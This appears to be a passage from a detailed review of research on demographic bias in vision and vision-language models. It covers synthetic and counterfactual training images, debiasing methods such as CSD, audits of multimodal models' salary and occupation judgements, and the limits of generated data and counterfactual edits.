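The classifier trained on images from the plain prompt had a larger gap than the one trained on biased photographs, even though its training set had equal numbers of all four groups. It recognised 77.5% of smiling women and 43.3% of smiling men. Detailed prompts removed most of that difference. Varying the head pose raised accuracy by more than three points but widened the gap again by almost three points.

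The extra details in the prompts were tailored to the test datasets. GPT-4 received CelebA's list of attributes, including double chins, neckties and rosy cheeks, and its instructions for UTKFace specified ages from 1 to 100 to suit that dataset's wide age range. This made the generated faces both more varied and more like the test photographs. The experiment cannot separate these two benefits, and only the first would help on an unfamiliar set of photographs.

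Prompts that balance the groups can still produce faces that resemble one another. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) used Flux.2, a recent image generator, to make 1,000 faces from a generic prompt and another 1,000 from prompts that cycled through descriptions of age, race and gender. The second set was far more balanced, but the average distance from each face to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.257 to 0.201 on a scale used in face recognition. Their method, which samples a numerical description of a face before generating the image, scored 0.751. Zhao and colleagues used detailed prompts and an older generator, so their faces may have varied more or less than these.

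### From one real dataset to another

AIM-Fair's gains hold on real photographs, but the team tested them only on photographs from the same dataset that they used to train each classifier. They trained one classifier on CelebA photographs, fine-tuned it on generated faces, and tested it on other CelebA photographs. They did the same with UTKFace. Basu and colleagues also tested their classifiers this way. A company that bought such a classifier would use it on photographs from outside these datasets.

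An and colleagues explain why fairness can disappear in the move. Suppose that some irrelevant feature D, such as image quality, takes two values and is spread evenly across the groups. If the classifier favours the same group in both cases, the overall gap is a weighted average:

$$\Delta = P(D=0)\,\Delta_{D=0} + P(D=1)\,\Delta_{D=1}$$

A classifier might have no gap on sharp photographs and a gap of 10 points on blurred ones. Its overall gap would be half a point in a collection that is 95% sharp and 7 points in one that is 30% sharp, although the classifier has not changed. If the original collection had no blurred photographs, testing on it could not have revealed the problem.

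Their experiment is close to AIM-Fair's UTKFace task, though it uses no synthetic faces. They trained gender classifiers on UTKFace, with race as the protected attribute, and tested them on FairFace. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 92.9% on UTKFace to 74.5% on FairFace, and its equalized-odds gap grew from 4.8 to 9.9 points. Laftr, a debiasing method that trains the classifier against a second network that predicts race, halved the gap on UTKFace to 2.4 points. On FairFace its gap was 9.8 points, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's.

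An and colleagues recovered part of it by continuing to train on FairFace photographs without gender labels. The classifier labels the photographs it is confident about, then learns to give the same answer when they are cropped, rotated or recoloured, with extra weight on groups where it is rarely confident. Accuracy on FairFace rose to 85.5%, and the gap fell to 5.7 points. The method requires photographs from the new setting, labelled by race.

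Other gains hold up better. In *FineFACE*, Manzoor and Rattani (2024) trained gender classifiers in the other direction, on FairFace, and tested them on UTKFace and on LFWA+, which contains photographs of public figures. Their method combines fine details from a network's early layers with broader features from its later ones. The table gives overall accuracy, then the standard deviation of accuracy across groups defined by race and gender, where lower is fairer.

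| Test photographs | Ordinary classifier | FineFACE |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 93.2%; 4.2 | 96.4%; 0.6 |
| LFWA+ | 95.3%; 7.7 | 98.6%; 1.9 |
| UTKFace | 81.9%; 11.1 | 88.5%; 5.0 |

On UTKFace, FineFACE's spread was eight times its value on FairFace but still less than half that of the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy on Black women fell from 96.2% on FairFace to 79.7% on UTKFace, so its near-perfect parity did not carry over. Manzoor and Rattani attribute this to the quality of the UTKFace images. The contrast with Laftr may be partly due to the training data, because FairFace is larger and more racially balanced than UTKFace, or to the method, because FineFACE improves the features for everyone instead of hiding race from the network.

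Later studies either test on other datasets or train on generated faces, but not both. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) trains on CelebA and tests on FairFace, UTKFace and DiveFace. During training, the network also learns to judge whether a caption fits the face, and some captions give the wrong gender. Krishnan reports better accuracy and less bias across racial and gender groups than existing methods, but the training uses captions instead of generated faces.

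Karpukhin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on generated faces to identify age, race and gender. Average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.7% on face-only images, and the mean gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 17.6 to 13.8 points. But they tested each model on images from its own training domain, to avoid penalising it for a difference in style. The test therefore leaves out the change in style that a classifier trained on generated faces would meet in real photographs.

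Their face-recognition test is more demanding. They trained a network entirely on about 500,000 synthetic faces, balanced by age, race and gender, then tested whether it could tell if two real photographs showed the same person. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, a collection with equal racial and gender groups, accuracy differed between groups by 0.043, compared with 0.087 and 0.068 for networks trained on two other synthetic sets. The training sets differed in size and one of the other networks was smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance. The balanced network was also less accurate overall on standard benchmarks. But because it didn't train on real photographs from the test collections, the result is stronger evidence of transfer than a test on the original dataset, although for a different task.

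No one appears to have run the corresponding test for attributes, which would mean training a classifier on one collection of photographs, fine-tuning it on balanced synthetic faces and testing it on a different collection. FairFace could serve for gender, but it has no labels for smiling. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) offers a broader set of 100,000 face images from four visual domains, labeled for 15 attributes, and reports that existing fairness methods performed worse on it than on older datasets.

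## Counterfactual training for multimodal language models

Unlike CLIP or a face classifier, multimodal language models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL answer in words. They pass a picture through an image encoder, convert the result into vectors that a language model can process alongside a question, and generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, v)$$

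where v is the image, x is the question and $y_t$ is token t of the desired answer.

Bias in a multimodal language model can appear in the words it uses to describe a person, the option it picks from a list or the salary it recommends. It can't be measured by checking the top 1,000 images in a sorted gallery, because these models don't sort one. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 called a female chief executive "an attractive subject for the photo". A model can also refuse to answer or say that it is unsure, which complicates any count of its choices.

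### Eighteen concepts instead of one

In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (ICCV 2025), Cheng, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned four multimodal language models on counterfactual images. They argue that earlier training sets such as SocialCounterfactuals are too narrow because they cover only occupations. Their dataset, CMSC, has about 60,000 images of 18 social concepts. Five concern personality (such as "compassionate" and "belligerent"), six concern responsibility (such as "family" and "weapon user") and seven concern education (such as "science" and "bad student").

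Each concept appears with 28 kinds of people, one for each combination of two genders, two age groups and the seven races in FairFace. The team first used Stable Diffusion XL to make separate images for each combination of gender and age, then used Prompt-to-Prompt to produce seven racial versions of each image. The racial versions therefore match closely. But men and women appear in different scenes, as do young and old people, so for gender and age CMSC is more a balanced dataset than a counterfactual one.

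The team used CLIP to remove images that did not match their prompts, and three experts voted to remove poor-quality or unsafe ones. If one version of a scene failed, the team discarded every version of that scene. Filtering reduced the test set from more than 50,000 images to 12,019. The training set has 48,134 images.

The prompts describe visible signs of each concept, such as clenched fists for "belligerent", so most images have a recognisable right answer. But some prompts contain stereotypes or mistakes. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) listed the prompts in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. The "university" prompt for older people describes someone in worn-out clothes whose education ended at middle school. If the team used this prompt as printed, the older half of the university images would teach the model something false.

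### Giving more weight to counter-stereotypical examples

To measure bias, the team adapted the skew score to the model's answers. The skew for women and "nurse", for example, compares women's share of the images that the model labels "nurse" with their share of the images that actually show nurses. MaxSkew and MinSkew are the highest and lowest values across all genders, races and ages, averaged over the concepts.

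Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning on balanced images is flawed because it treats every example alike. If a model already links nurses with women, a balanced dataset spends half of its nurse images on an association the model has already learned too well. They compare this to neutralising acid with plain water when an alkali would work better. The argument is somewhat overstated, because the ordinary loss is already larger for images the model gets wrong, so a biased model would learn more from a male nurse it mislabelled than from a female nurse it recognised.

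Their method, counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD), adds two adjustments. It first gives each training image a skew score, taken from whichever of the person's gender, race and age has the largest skew for that concept. Before each pass through the data, it keeps an over-represented image with probability 1/(1 + Skew). It keeps every under-represented image and repeats some of them. During training, it also weights the loss for each image:

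$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\text{Skew}(i)}\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

Suppose men and women each make up half of the nurse images, but 80% of the people the model labels as nurses are women. If gender is the most skewed attribute, the skew is 0.47 for women and −0.92 for men. The loss weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for women and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for men. Sampling keeps about 68% of the images of female nurses and duplicates half of the images of male nurses. Together, weighting and sampling give male nurses nearly nine times as much influence as female nurses.

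When each image is weighted by a single attribute, correcting one bias can interfere with correcting another. For example, if a model associates nursing too strongly with women and, to a slightly lesser degree, too weakly with older people, an image of an older female nurse will get less weight even though it would help correct the age bias.

### Results on generated images and on FairFace

The team trained LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, Qwen-VL-7B and Bunny-8B on CMSC, then tested them on held-out CMSC images, SocialCounterfactuals and FairFace. On CMSC, CSD lowered MaxSkew by 22% to 89% and brought MinSkew closer to zero in all four models. But a model that labelled every image correctly would have no skew on this test, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognise the 18 concepts in this generator's images.

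Some of the CMSC scores also look wrong. With seven equal racial groups, skew cannot exceed ln 7, about 1.95. The paper reports a MaxSkew of 3.98 for LLaVA-7B on the education concepts, which would require a group making up less than 2% of the images. Either the test set is much less balanced than described, or the team calculated the score differently.

FairFace is the only test on real photographs. Each cell in the table shows the original model, then ordinary fine-tuning on CMSC, then CSD.

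| Model | MaxSkew on FairFace | MinSkew on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.65 → 0.49 → 0.40 | −2.88 → −1.02 → −0.86 |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.59 → 0.41 → 0.38 | −3.36 → −1.31 → −0.71 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 0.85 → 0.69 → 0.26 | −1.63 → −1.39 → −0.77 |
| Bunny-8B | 0.53 → 0.42 → 0.26 | −1.14 → −1.00 → −0.90 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered MaxSkew by 18% to 31%, and CSD lowered it by 36% to 69%. In Qwen-VL, CSD reduced the most over-represented group from about 2.3 times its expected share of an answer to 1.3 times. Either half of CSD achieves most of the reduction on its own, since Qwen-VL's MaxSkew was 0.32 with resampling alone and 0.33 with the weighted loss alone.

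In the 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues say they took the labels for the FairFace test from SocialCounterfactuals, so the models had to guess the occupations of people in cropped portraits. The original models score the same in both versions of the paper, which suggests that the test did not change. If so, the CMSC models improved on real photographs and on occupations, which CMSC barely covers. This is a harder test than the one in the Harvard and Adobe experiment, where the example queries were professions from the training captions.

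The evidence from real photographs is still limited, since it comes from one collection of faces and one kind of question, with no error ranges. The question begins "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and requires the model to choose from a list. To follow that wording, the model has to use the features it ought to ignore, and few users would ask anything like it.

Chance could also account for much of the remaining skew. If a model assigned an occupation to 70 photographs without regard to race, the most represented of seven equally sized racial groups would have about 14 of them instead of 10, a skew of about 0.35, and the least represented would have about six, a skew of around −0.6. The results do not show how many photographs received each answer, so the scores after CSD could reflect either substantial bias or almost none.

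### Does a wider range of concepts help?

The 2024 version's main results come from models trained on SocialCounterfactuals, so the two versions of the paper can be used to compare training sets. With ordinary fine-tuning, CMSC gave better FairFace scores than SocialCounterfactuals for all four models, despite having about a third as many training images. Its advantage in MaxSkew was small, between 0.002 and 0.08, but was larger with reweighting, up to 0.19 for Bunny. LLaVA-7B has a MinSkew of exactly −0.8622 after reweighted training on either dataset, so one of these two figures may be a copying error.

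Cheng and colleagues attribute CMSC's advantage over SocialCounterfactuals to its variety of concepts. But CMSC also balances age throughout and uses FairFace's own seven racial categories, whereas SocialCounterfactuals has a single Asian group. A closer match between the training and test categories could produce the same advantage.

Training on one group of concepts at a time gave mixed results. Training Qwen-VL only on the responsibility images lowered its MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.85 to 0.66, a slightly better result than ordinary fine-tuning on all 18 concepts. But its MinSkew worsened from −1.63 to −3.47, which means the most under-represented group fell from about 20% of its expected share to about 3%. MaxSkew alone would not have shown this. Training on all 18 concepts avoided the problem, although the full set also has about three times as many images.

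### The cost in general ability

CSD barely affected the models' performance on VQAv2, TextVQA and MMBench, three general tests of answering questions about images. The largest loss was about half a percentage point. CLIP lost four to eight points on ImageNet in the SocialCounterfactuals experiments and the Harvard and Adobe experiments.

Keeping the loss in general performance small depends on a very low learning rate. In the 2024 version, raising Bunny's learning rate fiftyfold improved its MinSkew on FairFace from −1.07 to −0.86 but cut its TextVQA accuracy from 65.2% to 41.1%. Cheng and colleagues chose low learning rates to avoid such losses.

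Fine-tuning on real photographs has had greater drawbacks. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) describes a method that shows a model photographs of people from FairFace and three other collections and asks whether they have some trait, such as being moody. The photographs don't show whether they do, so training pushes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 50% each.

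Before training, the five models' answers differed significantly between men and women on 86% of personality traits and 56% of occupations, on average. Full fine-tuning lowered these shares to 38% and 29% on traits and occupations that the models had not trained on, but average accuracy on MMBench fell from 60% to 45%. LoRA fine-tuning lowered accuracy less, to 54%, but left significant differences on more traits (56%) and occupations (38%).

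The method may have lowered MMBench scores partly because its training and MMBench both use multiple-choice questions. The models learned not to judge character from a face, but they also learned to some degree to spread their probability evenly over the letters A, B and C, whatever the letters stood for. This would hurt performance on any multiple-choice test and would not correct a biased description.

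The same study found that fine-tuning increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five models it tested. In the CMSC experiment, what appears to be the same model had the most extreme MinSkew on FairFace of the four models. The studies compared it with different models, but its apparent bias clearly depends on the question.

### One set of faces, three tasks

In a January 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues used the same images in three tasks, which make up their benchmark, REFLECT. The images come from FOCUS, their dataset of face-only edits, which contains 480 images covering six occupations and ten race-gender groups.

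1. **Paired choice.** The model sees two versions of one photograph and picks the person who seems to earn more, to be better educated or to be more comfortable to approach for directions.
2. **Multiple choice.** The model sees one photograph and picks a salary bracket or an education level.
3. **Salary recommendation.** The model sees a photograph with a job title and a short biography, and names a salary. The team paired every photograph with 50 biographies for that job, which gave 24,000 requests.

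The five models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and DeepSeek-VL2. The detailed results cover four of them for the first two tasks and three for salary recommendations.

| Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choice, income | Favours men | Favours White people; Black women rarely win |
| Paired choice, education | Favours men in GPT-5 and Gemini; weaker and mixed in Llama and Qwen | Varies widely between models |
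| Paired choice, approachability | Favours women | Order varies between models |
| Multiple choice, salary | Higher for men in all four models | Mostly higher for White people |
| Multiple choice, education | Higher for women in GPT-5 and Llama, for men in Qwen | Less consistent than for salary |
| Salary recommendation | Usually small; larger in some jobs | Clear in Llama; depends on the job in Gemini |

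GPT-5 tended to pick the man as better educated when shown a man and a woman together, but assigned women higher education levels when shown one person at a time.

The size of the effect changed just as much. In the income pairs, Gemini chose the same group more than 90% of the time in 79% of the match-ups between groups. For approachability, it did so in only 3%. Gemini and GPT-5 gave the most one-sided answers about income, but neither showed a statistically significant overall effect of race or gender on recommended salaries. Llama showed a significant overall effect for race (p < 0.001).

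An overall test can miss effects that point in opposite directions in different jobs. Gemini's recommendations for cooks, for instance, differed significantly by both race and gender. But for GPT-5, only one of 18 tests on individual jobs was significant at the usual 5% level, about what chance would produce.

Part of the contrast comes from how the tasks work. In a paired choice, a model that rates one face very slightly higher will choose it every time, so a tiny preference can produce a one-sided result. A salary recommendation reflects the size of the preference, and the biography gives the model relevant information to use.

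The instructions differ too. In the paired task, the model is instructed to approximate how people might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes, so a model that knows common stereotypes and follows instructions should give stereotyped answers. In the multiple-choice task, the model is instructed to judge only by appearance, and in the salary task, to act as a hiring manager. The audit therefore can't separate the effect of the answer format from that of the instructions.

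Some low scores are also misleading. DeepSeek often gave the same multiple-choice answer to every photograph, which made its answers look almost equal across groups. In the paired task, the team discarded 19% of comparisons overall and 35% of those about approachability, mostly because a model refused to answer. The remaining results cover only the cases in which the models made a choice.

### Whether a gain carries over to other tasks

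Debiasing can lower measured bias on one task without changing it on others. CMSC trains a model to choose a label from a list, and its FairFace test has the same format. Neither shows whether the model would describe men and women differently or recommend different salaries for them. Running the fine-tuned models through REFLECT would test this directly, but Chen and colleagues audited only models without this training.

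Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, asked models which gender or race would do better at various jobs and allowed answers such as "both" or "equal". The models often gave a fair answer while their underlying probabilities still strongly favoured one group, so the measured bias on a single question depends on whether researchers use the answer or the probabilities. Training that changed only the most likely answer could leave that preference in place, and it could affect answers again when the question was worded differently.

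In August 2026, Xiao and colleagues compared several debiasing methods across formats. None of these methods fine-tunes the model. Their own method uses labelled photographs to find directions for gender and race inside the image encoder. For each new picture, it shifts the internal vectors towards the other groups, then blends the resulting predictions for the next word. This creates counterfactuals without generating images.

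On average across LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, counterfactual training reduced bias by 61% when the models chose between two occupations for people in generated images, and by 48% when they matched real UTKFace faces to words such as "terrorist". When the models described 700 real photographs of people in seven occupations, the gap between men and women in stereotyped words fell by 38%, and the gap in positive tone fell by 66%.

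A rival method, which deletes the gender direction from the image vectors, was less consistent across tests. In LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the bias score for occupation choice only slightly, from 23.2 to 22.4. In the descriptions, it cut the gap in tone from 1.74% to 1.03% but slightly widened the gap in stereotyped words, from 9.3 to 9.7.

Xiao and colleagues' method improved all of these scores, but they chose its strength separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of that benchmark's data. An assistant in everyday use would need a single setting for every kind of request.

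## Limits set by the image generator and by what an edit holds fixed

Xiao and colleagues' method creates its counterfactuals inside the model, but most of the others depend on an image generator. Generators such as Stable Diffusion were trained on web images with much the same skews as CLIP's training data, so their bias could pass into any model trained on their output.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the REFLECT audit, tested how much of an image generator's bias a new model picks up in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They took 2.77 million photographs from Conceptual Captions, the collection that the Pinpoint team later edited, and used Stable Diffusion to generate a new image from each caption. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photographs with the generated images and trained OpenCLIP, an open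 version of CLIP, on each mix. They did not ask for balanced groups, so the experiment shows how the generator's default output affects a model.

### Bias after one round of generated images

The team measured the gap between groups in how often a text search found the right photograph. On FairFace, they measured self-similarity and person preference, as the Pinpoint experiment did. The table shows how each gap changed as the share of generated images rose.

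| Measure | Gender | Age | Ethnicity | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Conceptual Captions | Shrank | Grew | No clear trend | Unchanged |
| Search, COCO | No clear trend | Not tested | Not tested | No clear trend |
| Self-similarity, FairFace | Shrank | Shrank | No clear trend | Not tested |
| Person preference, FairFace | No clear trend | No clear trend | No clear trend | Not tested |

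Of the 12 bias gaps, one grew, three shrank, one stayed the same and seven fluctuated. Some of the fluctuation is probably noise, although the team averaged three training runs. The Conceptual Captions test set has 2,231 images of White people but only 16 of Middle Eastern people, so finding one more of those 16 would raise that group's recall by six points.

The team also trained two captioning models, ClipCap and a standard Transformer, on COCO photographs and generated replacements. To measure bias, they masked the words that name a person's gender or skin tone and checked how well a classifier could guess it from the rest of the caption. They then subtracted the score for human-written captions, so a positive score means the model adds bias. For skin tone, ClipCap's score rose from 1.1 with photographs alone to 3.1 with generated images alone, while the Transformer scored 2.2 in both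 cases. For gender, the Transformer's score rose from 3.6 to 7.6 when a fifth of the images were generated, but was 2.2 with generated images alone.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. The original photographs may already be as skewed as the generator's images, so swapping one for the other changes little. Stable Diffusion also tends to blur faces when it generates images of several people, and a model can't learn much about gender or age from a blurred face. If blurring caused some of the improvement, that part would disappear with a better generator.

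Generated images also affected accuracy unevenly. OpenCLIP searched COCO and Flickr photographs about as well with any mix of real and generated training images. ClipCap's score for matching human-written captions fell from 105.0 to 102.4 as the generated share of its training images rose to 80%, then to 84.6 when all of them were generated.

### Repeated rounds

The CLIP fine-tuning experiments used generated images for a single round of training. Future generators will train on web data that contains more synthetic images, so errors could build up over several rounds.

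Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of models in which each generator learned from the previous generator's images and each classifier from the previous classifier's labels. On CelebA, where the classifiers predicted attractiveness, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority gender group eventually disappeared from the generated faces.

The FairFace experiment used one generator throughout and passed only the labels down a chain of classifiers. Accuracy at recognising gender fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, and the equalized-odds gap grew by about 20 points. However, the first classifier was barely better than chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

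Even before any repetition, the FairFace generator produced too few faces from the six groups other than White, although its training data had roughly equal racial groups. A classifier labeled the generated faces by race, so its mistakes could explain some of the shortage. Wyllie and colleagues tried to fill each training batch with equal numbers from every group. This made the classifiers fairer on the three other datasets but not on FairFace, because there were too few faces from those six groups to choose from.

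*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) suggests that deeper image generators can exaggerate imbalances in their training data. When generators were trained on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines, a shallow one roughly reproduced those proportions, while deeper ones produced even more sixes. The same exaggeration appeared with faces when 58% of the training images showed women.

A dataset can have the right number of images per group and still lose some kinds of image within a group. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained a generator for six rounds on small pictures of clothes, mixing real pictures with the previous generator's output. After the last round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their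 original share. A face dataset could likewise contain enough Indian women but few who look typical. The team used small training sets and deliberately disturbed some of the synthetic pictures, so the size of the loss may not apply to faces.

Ordinary quality scores may not reveal the problem either. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text became more biased even as they got better at predicting text.

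But bias doesn't have to grow. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) reports that, in tests on digits and objects, the change in bias depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives an upper limit on the growth. The limit depends on how much of the data comes from models and on whether a model's predictions have the same skew as its training data. The decline was also much slower when Wyllie and colleagues made half of the training data real.

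### Stereotypes that remain after the prompt names race and gender

Counterfactual datasets avoid the generator's most obvious bias, its choice of who appears, by naming the person's race and gender in the prompt. The generator still chooses the person's age, clothes, make-up, pose and surroundings. If g is the group, o is the occupation and z stands for these details, the generator samples from

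$$P(z \mid g, o)$$

Naming the groups makes each one equally common in every occupation, but other details can still differ between groups. This is why the women in the Harvard and Adobe images tended to wear earrings, and why the "football players" in SocialCounterfactuals played different sports depending on their race. Chen and colleagues found that culturally specific words in a caption, such as "turban" or "tribal", could also lead to stereotyped pictures.

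Some details the generator adds depend on both gender and occupation, and these can do more harm in training than details that depend on only one. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses, but the generator puts a white coat on 90% of the male doctors, 50% of the female doctors and 10% of the nurses of either gender. A model that identifies doctors by their coats would recognise 90% of the male doctors and 50% of the female doctors, even though gender and occupation are unrelated in the data.

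Age is easy to overlook because many prompts don't mention it. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had a generator draw a person doing an activity or feeling an emotion. LLaVA described the picture in up to 60 words, the generator drew a new picture from that description, and the cycle repeated. The people tended to become younger, and those in the emotion pictures also tended to look more female. The study did not retrain either model, so the drift came from associations the models already had. In a dataset that varies gender but leaves age to the generator, the men and women could differ in age without the developer noticing.

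Image quality and faithfulness to the prompt can also differ between groups, according to earlier work cited in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026). A developer can remove the failed images, as Howard and colleagues did for SocialCounterfactuals, and keep the number of images per group equal, but the affected group's remaining images may be less varied. Measuring how much the faces differ within each group would show whether this has happened.

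### The objection that race and gender can't be detached

Better generators could fix many of these faults, but it would still be unclear what it means to show "the same person" as another race or gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that such questions often rest on a mistake about what social groups are.

They criticise causal diagrams in which arrows lead from a person's sex to other facts, such as the university department they apply to. To isolate one effect, a researcher changes sex and holds the other facts fixed. This assumes modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that a researcher can change without altering the others.

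Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Sunday Mass and papal infallibility are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than effects of it. If all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. In the same way, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. A researcher who holds such features fixed while changing sex has not isolated the effect of sex, because sex would have a different social meaning without them.

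The argument also applies to images. Hair, dress and posture are part of how people recognise someone as a woman, so redrawing only a male chief executive's face does not show how he would have looked as a woman. Redrawing the whole image doesn't either, because it adds the generator's learned associations with female chief executives. Kasirzadeh (2021) similarly concludes in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that counterfactuals about race and gender can require an incoherent theory of social categories.

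One reply is that an edit only needs to test which visible cues a model relies on. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, treat a change of age or sex as a change in how the X-ray would look, not as something that could happen to the patient. If two pictures differ only in the visible skin and CLIP gives them different scores for "doctor", then CLIP's score depends on the skin, whatever race and gender are.

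Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that researchers could run such tests, for example by describing a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility to a decision-maker and observing the decision. But they reject calling the result the effect of a category apart from everything that makes it up.

The reply therefore defends a claim about cues, but not a claim to have measured bias against women or Black people as such. This matters in practice because the methods change different cues. Pinpoint keeps the hair and clothes, so a model that gives lower scores to feminine hairstyles would score both versions alike and appear unbiased. SocialCounterfactuals lets the hair and clothes change with the face, so the same model would appear biased, but the test would not show which cue was responsible.

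### What else should change with the edited feature?

What an edit holds fixed also affects models trained on the edited images. The clearest comparison is in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, September 2026), which tested three kinds of edit on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. The classifier had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

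The team selected the training images so that most of the men were healthy and most of the women had the condition. This gave the classifier a misleading shortcut through sex. For each real image, they then added a synthetic one, with the link between sex and disease reversed. They assumed that age affects the risk of effusion and that both affect lung volume, and they made the edits in three ways:

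- **Fixed-variable edits** change the chosen feature and keep the others at their original values. Adding fluid leaves the lung volume and the patient's age as they were.
- **Associative edits** also change whatever tends to accompany the chosen feature in the data. Adding fluid shrinks the lungs and makes the patient look older, because patients with effusion are older on average.
- **Causal edits** change only the assumed effects of the chosen feature. Adding fluid shrinks the lungs but leaves the patient's age alone.

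Changing the disease shifted the patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with associative edits, 3.5 with fixed-variable edits and 3.8 with causal edits.

The next table shows how well the classifiers detected effusion, measured by AUC. The CheXpert column averages results across many combinations of bias level and share of labelled images. The other columns show results on MIMIC, a separate collection of X-rays. The age gap is the difference in AUC between the best and worst age groups. Each cell gives the result for edited images, then for entirely new images made under the same assumptions.

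| Images added | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, MIMIC | Age gap, MIMIC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 87.3% | 8.7 |
| Fixed-variable | 79.8%; 80.7% | 89.1%; 89.2% | 6.2; 5.5 |
| Associative | 81.5%; 82.2% | 89.4%; 89.0% | 7.7; 7.0 |
| Causal | 81.7%; 82.3% | 89.7%; 89.2% | 6.7; 5.2 |

On CheXpert, causal edits improved AUC by 2.8 points, about three times as much as fixed-variable edits did. But they were only 0.1 points better than associative edits, so most of the advantage came from letting related features change rather than from modeling the direction of cause and effect. The advantage appeared mainly when few images had labels, and the three approaches performed similarly when every image had them.

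The direction mattered more for fairness. Associative edits reduced the age gap least, probably because they made healthy patients younger and sick patients older, which strengthened an existing link between age and disease. The synthetic images were meant to address the gap between men and women, but on MIMIC it barely changed, from 2.1 points without them to between 1.9 and 2.0 with them.

A generator also can't supply what its training data lacks. When every man in the training set was healthy and every woman had the condition, AUC was no better than chance (50.3%) without synthetic images and only 52.7% with causal edits. Causal edits also need a correct causal diagram. When Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately reversed the diagram's arrows in a separate test on coloured digits, the causal method did only as well as the worse of the other two methods.

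Pinpoint resembles the fixed-variable approach, while SocialCounterfactuals is closer to the associative one because its generator fills in whatever usually accompanies the words in the prompt. The X-ray results suggest that correcting a gender bias this way could strengthen an age bias. A causal edit might avoid that, but it would need an agreed account of how race and gender affect hair, clothes and posture. There is clinical evidence that fluid compresses the lungs, but no comparable evidence of how race and gender affect clothes. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, some of the relationships between these traits and a person's appearance aren't causal.

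### Would real images work better?

If generated images bring these problems, developers might do better to look for more photographs. The broadest evidence again comes from medical imaging, though it concerns scans rather than photographs of people. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, October 2026) reviewed 160 studies. Adding synthetic images to real ones was associated with median improvements of 4.3% in classification accuracy and 5.3% in recall. For segmentation, where a model outlines a structure such as a tumour, the median improvement was only 1.2%. Training on synthetic images alone generally gave worse results than training on real ones, with a median drop of 10.2% for segmentation.

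These figures measure overall performance, not gaps between groups. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez judged only 60 of the studies to have a low risk of bias in their methods, and about three-quarters used GANs, an older type of generator. The figures support using synthetic images as a supplement. However, adding real images to a biased synthetic set, or the reverse, can create the shortcut that Qraitem and colleagues describe.

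The result isn't universal. In *Synthetic Data Boosts AI Fairness*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Dr. Gichoya says that models trained only on synthetic medical images can match those trained on real ones, though her team got better results from using both.

A fairer comparison would test adding generated images against adding the same number of real ones. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They fine-tuned CLIP for several recognition tasks, using either images from Stable Diffusion or relevant photographs retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data. The models fine-tuned on photographs did as well as or better than those fine-tuned on generated images. The generator can only draw on what it learned from its training photographs, and it may add errors.

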